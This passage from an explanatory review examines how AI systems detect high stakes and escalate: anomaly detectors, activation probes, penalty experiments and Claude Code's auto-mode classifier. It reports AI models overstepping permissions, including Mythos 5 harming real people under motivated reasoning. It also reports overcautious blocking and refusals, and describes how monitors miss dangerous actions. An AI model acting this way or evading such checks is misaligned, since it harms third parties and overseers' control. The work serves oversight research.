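The maximum is 1 if either detector flags the case. Suppose M hides the production of a toxic gas by spreading the reaction over three parts of a chemical plant. C detects nothing wrong with any of the parts and returns 0. But the design passed because M worked out what C would miss, and this reasoning played no role in M's honest designs. A should therefore return 1, so M cannot lower its training penalty by exploiting what C misses.

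One of the difficulties Matolcsi described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* concerns an AI that guards a diamond while cameras watch the vault. Developers want an alarm if the AI steals the diamond and makes the cameras show a false picture. But if a robber brings a new type of drill and the AI honestly stops the theft, the diamond stays in place for a somewhat unusual reason, which could cause a false alarm. Others at the Center expected only much stranger events to cause false alarms. Matolcsi expected false alarms constantly, but noted that the two sides could hardly settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

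A broader definition of "the usual reason" would reduce false alarms but might miss betrayals. A model that behaves well in training to gain power later, and then betrays its operators to gain power, acts for the same reason both times. Matolcsi did not see why there had to be a definition that would catch such a betrayal without also flagging many harmless events.

The Center had another idea for telling deception from novelty: developers could delete half of a model's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. If the model was tampering with two cameras, one may now show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If it was honestly guarding the diamond, the robber may get it, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi called the idea clever but pointed out that it fails when the robber is also trying to tamper with the cameras. Half of an honest defence then protects only some of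 the cameras, so their pictures disagree and the detector flags the honest AI.

Even a working anomaly detector would miss many of the errors that concern an operator who escalates by stakes. When the hospital's student swaps the two tablets, it chooses the cheaper product with the same active ingredient, as it has done correctly many times before. This order is dangerous, but it looks benign for the same reason the earlier ones did.

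### Checking a fast model without running the slow one

Matolcsi also described a simpler version of the problem, "safe distillation", that closely resembles a student-teacher setup. Developers have a slow model they trust and train a fast model to give the same answers. They want a check that takes no longer than the fast model and flags any answer that differs from the slow model's. The slow model's answers therefore define what counts as an anomaly. A solution would be an almost ideal rule for escalation, because it would send the teacher only the questions on which the student's answer differs from the teacher's.

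Such a check could exist because the fast model has learned to solve the same problems, so its internal state may contain enough information to predict the slow model's answer, even when it deliberately gives a different one. But Matolcsi was very pessimistic about finding that information. A strong chess program and a search of every possible game often choose the same move, but Matolcsi could not imagine matching the program's internal calculations to the steps of the search. The same difficulty applies to a model that answers at once and another that reasons at length, searches the web or consults people.

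The argument for hope also assumes that the fast model knows the right answer. In Matolcsi's version, the fast model is the smarter of the two, and developers worry that it will withhold what it knows. But if a student lost some of the teacher's knowledge in distillation, its internal state may contain nothing that could be used to predict the teacher's answer. Safe distillation could expose a student that hides what it knows, but would help much less with one that is confidently wrong.

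### Estimating a probability too small to sample

The Center also needs a way to measure probabilities such as one in a trillion. If the detector took a minute per test, a trillion tests would take almost two million years of computing. The researchers want to deduce the probability from the structure of M and C instead.

Their 2024 essay illustrates this with a layer-by-layer method. M followed by C is one large neural network, whose layers each transform the numbers they receive. The researchers describe the inputs with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and estimate the distribution that the first layer produces from it. They repeat this for each layer until they reach C's output, and their estimate is the probability that this output is 1. For example, suppose C flags an action only if 20 internal measurements are all extreme, and each is extreme on one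 input in 100. If the measurements are independent, the probability that C flags an action is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40.

The researchers consider this method fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes the same property again and compares the two answers. The answers always match, but without a record of how the first was computed, the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that they match half the time.

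A commenter on the essay expected errors of this kind in both directions. If a model runs ten checks before it acts, and a single event that occurs once in 1,000 inputs makes all ten pass, the true probability that it acts is one in 1,000. A method that treats the checks as independent would give an estimate of 10^-30. The estimate can also be too high. A model might invent fake instructions for a biological weapon in a novel but never give real ones, and a method that cannot distinguish the two would indicate a danger that does not exist. Xu agreed with these concerns and thought it "not that likely" that everything would work as hoped.

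The estimate also becomes harder as the detector improves. A judge that reasons at length, questions M and runs experiments uses far more computation than a single pass through a network, and its verdict may depend on facts about the outside world. Xu thought long reasoning would probably not add too much difficulty, mainly because estimating the result of a single pass is already very hard. As of the 2024 essay, the researchers had not beaten the best sampling methods in their experiments.

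### The Center's work since 2025

Since 2025 the Center has concentrated on estimation, guided by a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling with a similar amount of computing. Neyman's example shows why such a method might do much better. If C flags an output only when three independent conditions hold, and each holds once in a million inputs, the probability of a flag is 10^-18. Estimating that directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

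Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) describes an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network, on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder, because training gives them structure that random ones lack. The Center hopes to record that structure as it appears during training and use it to correct the estimates.

The essay *Where did D go?* criticizes the choice of inputs in this work. Adversarial training needs an estimate for inputs that an adversary has chosen to cause a catastrophe, but the Center's results in *Competing with sampling* all concern distributions that researchers fixed in advance. A model could behave well on inputs from those distributions and still respond to a trigger that only its attacker knows.

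The detector itself has received less attention. Winer writes that one of the things the plan needs is "something to align to", a mathematically defined function, however slow, that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. This is a more general version of C, and Winer considers it the most neglected part of the Center's programme. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now optional and mostly "on the back burner". According to Winer, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

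Christiano returned to lead the Center in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he described its programme as two bets. One is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than people make its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the Center will find out within six to twelve months.

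## Do cheap classifiers recognize high stakes?

A catastrophe detector that investigates every output at length is too slow for a student that has to answer in seconds. Researchers have built and tested stakes classifiers that use little compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify conversations in which a language model's behaviour could do significant harm.

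### How the probes work

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. One of their examples is a general-purpose chatbot that gives users medical or investment advice.

The probe monitors Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each of the model's 80 layers produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation. The probe uses only the numbers from layer 31. The simplest version averages each of the 8,192 numbers across the tokens, multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results. A sigmoid function, σ, then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

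The version that did best in development, the attention probe, has two lists of weights, θ_v and θ_q. If a_s is the list of numbers for token s, then

score = σ(Σ_s w_s · (θ_v · a_s)), where w_s = exp(θ_q · a_s) / Σ_r exp(θ_q · a_r)

The product θ_v · a_s measures how strongly a token points to high stakes, and w_s determines how much weight that token gets. In one of the paper's examples, the word "jammer" points to high stakes, but most of the weight falls on "research" and "purposes", so the probe scores the request as low-stakes. Probes that read only the last token did consistently worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

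The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison doesn't count the monitored model's own computation, which is fair if the operator is running that model anyway and can read its internal state.

### The training and test data

OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the training data, starting with pairs of situations that had similar people and subjects but different stakes. In the high-stakes situation of one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste into the sea. In the low-stakes one, another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then generated messages that someone in each situation might send, and varied their tone, length, language and style.

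GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message, and its own confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7, low confidence, or the most obvious giveaway words, which left about 8,000.

The six test sets came from other sources:

- chatbot conversations that involve harmful requests;
- prompts written to provoke harmful answers;
- medical reports;
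- conversations between doctors and patients;
- social media posts, many of them about mental health;
- synthetic conversations with an AI that uses software tools.

GPT-4o labelled these too. The researchers again removed ambiguous cases and balanced each set so that half its examples were high-stakes. The sets range from 86 to 2,984 examples.

The probes were compared with Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of these models were prompted to classify whether a conversation was high-stakes, and others were fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probes.

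### How well the probes did

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen high-stakes example a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The attention probe averaged 0.916 over the six test sets, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.929 when prompted to classify the conversations. On synthetic test data, the probe scored more than 0.99.

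A student will often have fewer than 70 billion parameters, but this seems to matter little. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.887, slightly above the same model's 0.877 when prompted. Another table in the paper gives the prompted models higher scores, 0.916 for the small one and 0.970 for the large one, so it is uncertain whether the probe does better than prompting. These results give some support to Christiano's side of the 2018 debate, at least where the stakes are visible in the text.

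An operator also has to choose a threshold, and AUROC does not show how a classifier performs at any particular one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model about 55%. These figures are rough because the smallest test set has only 43 low-stakes examples, so a 1% rate there amounts to less than one false alarm. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

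The probe ranked inputs significantly better when its training data included 32 examples from the setting where it would be used. With more of these examples, up to 256, it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. However, half of the examples were high-stakes. If only one input in 1,000 is high-stakes, an operator who samples at random has to read about 128,000 inputs to find the 128 high-stakes examples for a set of 256.

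### When high-stakes inputs are rare

Balanced test sets also make a classifier's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. The table applies the measured rates to a million inputs, of which 1,000 are high-stakes.

| Classifier and false-alarm rate | High-stakes inputs caught | High-stakes inputs missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, 1% | 430 | 570 | 9,990 | 4.1% |
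| Best language model, 1% | 550 | 450 | 9,990 | 5.2% |
| Probe, 20% | about 860 | about 140 | 199,800 | 0.4% |

McKenzie and colleagues consider a false-alarm rate of 20–40% acceptable if a flag only leads to further analysis, and their curves show that the probe catches far more high-stakes inputs at that setting. The 860 in the table is an estimate based on the assumption that the scores of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs each follow a bell curve, with the two bell curves fitted to the AUROC of 0.916 and the 43% catch rate.

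Whether the looser threshold is worthwhile depends on the price of the teacher. In the earlier example, escalating a grave question prevents an average loss of $90, and escalating a routine one prevents a loss of four cents. If the teacher costs ten cents per question, the looser threshold prevents about $38,700 in additional losses and adds about $11,400 in net costs from false alarms. If the teacher is a person who costs $5 per question, even the strict threshold loses money, because its correct flags save about $36,600 after paying for the person's time, while its false alarms cost about $49,600.

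Neither threshold is safe enough when a single error would be catastrophic, because even the looser one misses about 14% of high-stakes inputs.

### What the probe has learned to detect

GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a high AUROC means that the probe's scores agree with GPT-4o's labels. The paper's main contributors checked these labels by rating 20 examples from each test set. When they sorted their ratings into high and low, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78%. So GPT-4o's labels are about what an educated reader would choose, but no specialists checked for dangers that such a reader would miss.

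GPT-4o was instructed to judge whether a situation was high-stakes. An escalation rule needs a slightly different judgment of how much depends on the model's response. A request to correct the spelling in a letter about a terminal illness comes from a grave situation, but a poor response does little damage. The invoice with one altered digit is an ordinary situation, but a wrong response could lose the whole payment. For medical advice, the two judgments are mostly the same.

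Removing the ambiguous cases made the test easier than live use. An operator cannot discard every message that GPT-4o would score between 4 and 7, and those are the messages a classifier is most likely to get wrong. Miss and false-alarm rates would probably both be higher in practice.

Some results suggest that the probe reacts to text that merely sounds grave. A classifier that only counted words classified 88.9% of the training data correctly. Its most useful words included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. When the researchers wrote difficult prompts by hand, the probe flagged a question from someone who had used the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". The probe could also miss high-stakes prompts, such as those that advocated "responsible money laundering" or put a harmful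 request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona.

The probe has learned more than vocabulary. It did far better on the six test sets than a classifier based on word statistics, although both learned from the same synthetic messages.

The probe's misses on the tool-use conversations are more worrying for escalation. When an AI supplies live data to a trading company, a routine request for a stock price is high-stakes, because people may trade on the answer. The probe missed many cases with the hidden stakes that concerned Zhu, where the wording is ordinary and the danger comes from the setting.

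The reported miss rates cover only dangers that GPT-4o could detect from the text, so they exclude any hidden stakes that both GPT-4o and the classifiers missed.

### Confident errors about stakes

McKenzie and colleagues also tested the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scored every conversation, and a language model then scored those whose probe scores were closest to the median, where the researchers assumed the probe was least certain. The cascade averaged the two scores for these conversations. With most of the language models, it ranked conversations better than either part did alone. One version matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model while sending that model only 40% of the conversations.

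This cascade has the same weakness as one that escalates based on the student's confidence. If the probe gives a dangerous request a very low score, the request never reaches the language model. The student and the probe can both be confidently wrong on the same input, as with the hospital's two tablets, because the probe's input is the student's internal state.

Choosing cases near the median also works only because the test sets are balanced, which puts the median roughly between the high-stakes and low-stakes examples. In traffic where one input in 1,000 is high-stakes, the median lies in the middle of the low-stakes inputs. The 40% of inputs nearest the median would then contain only about 7% of the high-stakes ones, by the same bell-curve estimate.

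McKenzie and colleagues would not recommend this selection rule for real use, where a high-stakes flag would be meant to trigger further processing. Sending the highest-scoring inputs to the teacher fixes the problem with the median, and the teacher can then filter out the false alarms. However, inputs that the probe wrongly scored low still never reach the teacher.

An operator could have someone read a random sample of the unflagged inputs. At the strict threshold, a sample of 10,000 would contain about six of the 570 misses. That is enough to roughly estimate the miss rate, but the student would still handle nearly all the missed inputs.

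Another option is to run a language model on every input and escalate whenever either it or the probe flags the input. The paper reports that the two seem to make different errors. If their errors were fully independent, together they would miss about 26% of high-stakes inputs, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. But running the language model on every input would lose most of the savings that made the probe attractive, and both would probably miss an input whose danger is not apparent from its text.

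### Telling a model what an error costs

Recognizing stakes is useful only if something acts on that information. An operator could tell the student how bad an error would be and let it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether language models make that decision well in *Act or Escalate?*.

Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The expected-loss rule determines the right choice, assuming the person never errs. For example, if an error is four times as bad as escalating, a model should escalate when its prediction is less than 75% likely to be right.

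The prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, for example 91%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this number, without mentioning costs, to estimate the accuracy at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate was over 100%, which means that it tended to escalate however accurate the prediction was. The choice of model therefore also determines the escalation policy, and an operator who doesn't test for this won't know what that policy is.

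They then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected loss.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

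Stating the stakes barely helped the smaller model until it could also reason before answering. Needing to reason is a drawback in a student model, which is supposed to be fast and use little compute.

Training worked much better. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on film recommendations, which were not in the training data. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its rate of correct choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error was four times as bad as escalating.

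The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to do arithmetic with two numbers from the prompt, the chance of an error and its cost. In practice, a student model would have to estimate both. The experiment shows that a small model can follow the expected-loss rule, but doesn't test whether it can recognize stakes.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Other researchers have tested the same ability with exam questions. In a typical prompt, a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model should then answer only if it is at least λ/(1 + λ) confident, which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100.

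In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. Even at the highest penalties, the models answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Both models would still have done better by declining every question, which scores 0, because overconfident answers passed the threshold.

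Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same with 11 leading models on mathematics, science and medical questions. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even when a wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty.

Putting the penalty into the training reward did change behaviour. A small model trained on mathematics problems with a penalty of 10 gave wrong answers 2.75% of the time, compared with 11.4% without a penalty, and declined about a third of the questions. The method works best with a separate model for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly. An operator might instead train several students, each for a different level of stakes, and use a stakes classifier to choose between them. High-stakes inputs that the classifier missed would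 then go to the least cautious student.

A model that declines often may not be responding to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, telling them how confident they should be before answering. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. An operator whose student escalates often should therefore check whether it escalates more when the stakes are higher.

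Some of the evidence is positive. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used prompts that gave the points for right, wrong and refused answers. In Moon's summary, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, though not as often as they should have. They chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares answers to 1,000 questions with and without an option to decline. According to Moon, this line of work shows that a model's confidence predicts when it declines and, in one model, causes it to decline. Models may therefore use their confidence without adjusting well to the penalty for an error.

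Points on an exam may also be a poor substitute for real consequences. Developers train chatbots to be careful about medicine and self-harm, so a question about a child's medication dose could make a model more cautious than a warning that it will lose 100 points. None of these experiments compares the two.

### Recognizing harm and acting anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied a case in which the stakes were harm to people. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions against people who had nothing to do with the test. The test gave the model internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs.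 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

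With more evidence, the model more often answered that the action would harm a real person and was not allowed. After about four additions, it usually gave that answer. But it still took the action in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also explicitly told it not to act, it still acted in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often acted in circumstances where, if asked, they said that acting would harm real people.

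In many runs, the models never considered the harm. They reasoned about it explicitly in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they went ahead, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the target was simulated, and its mistakes always favoured continuing with the task. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning". They also suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to check this.

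The result is limited because all the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges and the size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the target was real, they saw a clear gap in three models. Newer Anthropic models took such actions less often, but they were also more likely to identify the scenario as a possible alignment test, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

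The experiment suggests that an operator should not rely on a model to interrupt its own task and escalate when the stakes are high. The same model may judge the stakes better when asked about them separately, and ordinary software can then escalate the case regardless of what the model would have done next. Wang and colleagues similarly improved scores by applying the threshold outside the model.

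The separate judge needs access to the facts, not just the acting model's account of them. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid justifications can make its harmful behaviour harder for monitors to catch. If a judge had read only Mythos 5's explanation that its target was simulated, it might have found no reason to escalate. An activation probe could have a similar problem, since it reads the acting model's internal state. McKenzie and colleagues did not test their probes on models whose own reasoning had led them to justify a harmful action.

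## What happens when deployed systems escalate by consequence?

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, checks what a proposed action could damage, regardless of how confident the agent is. It uses a separate judge that never reads the agent's explanations of its own actions. Because it examines proposed actions, auto mode is a kind of catastrophe detector, though it also blocks much smaller harms. Anthropic released it in March 2026 and has since made it the default. OpenAI had tried a different design in September 2025, when it began routing emotionally sensitive ChatGPT messages to another model. That router was a stakes classifier, because it examined the user's message before any answer existed.

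### Approval fatigue

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each of these steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests, and that people who keep approving requests stop paying close attention to them. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

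Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the longer plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read those more closely. (People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.)

A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. A needless request takes a user only a few seconds to answer, but after enough of them people turn off the checks, and then nobody reviews the dangerous commands either.

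### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode divides actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do specific actions that the user has allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. All other actions go to a classifier. They include most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

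The tiers resemble the test Christiano proposed in 2018 of whether anyone can undo an action. The classifier's default instructions are similar, with more than twenty rules against actions such as deleting things irreversibly, sending internal data elsewhere, switching off logs and changing shared systems.

The classifier is a full language model, at launch Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also run the agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving an action, and removes the results of earlier actions because they might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a test of harmful actions. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

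The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. In this cascade, possible harm rather than low confidence triggers the step that uses more compute.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it stops. Blocking usually does little harm here because a coding agent can wait or try something else, unlike the student that controls a power grid.

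### How a second look clears real dangers

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went further than the user wanted. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The table's last column is calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

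| Test set | First check alone | Both checks | What the second check cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | About 810 of 850 false alarms |
| 52 overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | About 5 of 49 correct flags |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 39 of 982 correct flags |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions. It examines only actions the first check flagged, so it cannot catch any that the first check missed. If the first check misses a share m₁ of dangerous actions and the second wrongly clears a share m₂ of those it receives, the total miss rate is m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂, which cannot be lower than m₁.

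The second check misses real dangers because they often come with the same evidence that clears false alarms. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude then tries to force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to the force-push but does not authorize it. As Christiano expected, recognizing a drastic action was the easy part. The classifier failed at judging what the user would accept, which is closer to the understanding Zhu thought such systems would lack.

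The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be roughly 9% to 30%. No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The 52 cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangers nobody noticed.

Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how common and how costly dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then per million actions the second check prevents about 81,000 false alarms but lets through about 104 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false alarms prevented. If a false alarm costs ten cents, the second check saves money only if the average dangerous action costs less than $78. Deleting an old branch of code may cost less than that, but deleting a customer database costs far more.

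This calculation leaves out how users react to frequent interruptions. A session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the first check alone, and after about 5,000 with both checks. If using the first check alone, which is stricter, led users to switch off auto mode, it would protect them less than using both.

An operator can set different levels of caution for different actions. For example, Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies", including leaks of code or passwords, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

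### Comparing people with the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

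The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than requiring the classifier's approval alone.

The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

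The study is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but it has several limits:

- The testers were not protecting their own work. Someone whose own database was at risk might have read the request more carefully.
- The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study does not show how either side handles borderline cases.
- Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier on these tasks. A reviewer who rejected every request would have scored 100%.
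- The company that sells the product commissioned the study.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in all sessions.

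Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also make it the default on most of those plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice depends on people doing much better than the testers did when they deliberately review a few important actions. The study did not test whether they do, and even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

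### Ambiguous requests

An independent test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code branches. In one request, the user asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people's jobs had similar names. A fixed policy defined which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent exceeded its permission in 142 of its 253 actions, and auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

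Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never received. In this test, files in the project folder recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited those files directly, which auto mode allows without a check. These edits accounted for 93 actions, 51 of which exceeded the agent's permission. Of the 160 actions that the classifier examined, 91 exceeded the agent's permission, and it missed 64 of them (70.3%).

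The choice of requests explains much of the remaining difference between the two miss rates. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues say the two rates are not directly comparable. An out-of-scope action is also not always serious, since cancelling a colleague's abandoned job may do little harm.

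The classifier blocked about 30% of the forbidden actions it examined and 32% of the permitted ones, so a block was almost no evidence of whether an action was allowed. Raising the stakes, for example by moving jobs from a test system to a live one, lowered the miss rate across all actions from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised the false-alarm rate from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode responded to higher stakes mostly by blocking more actions, whether forbidden or permitted.

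Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code missed 54% of forbidden actions, Codex 93% and Qwen Code 80%. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets but did not say that it could delete only the user's own files.

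The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and had the products judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rule added | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate on the original requests rose from 54% to 67% because its verdicts vary between runs. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions in three runs.

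Replacing the classifier with a stronger model did not have the same effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second check and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

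Escalating to a more capable teacher doesn't help if the teacher lacks the same fact as the student. Adding the results of earlier actions didn't help on its own either. In a common test that used several models as the classifier, the miss rate was 58% without those results and 62% with them. With the rule in the request, it was 9% without the results and 2% with them. The classifier needed information on both what the user permitted and who owned the item.

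Codex made a different kind of error even when it had the rule. It rates both how well the user authorized an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run, among the forbidden actions it rated as poorly authorized, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it considered the damage small or reversible. The expected-loss rule might support some of those approvals, but a user who had forbidden the actions would not want them approved.

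When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the test's own answers, so the rules were always complete and correct. Real users would have to think of them in advance or answer the agent's questions, and the researchers did not measure how much work that would take.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

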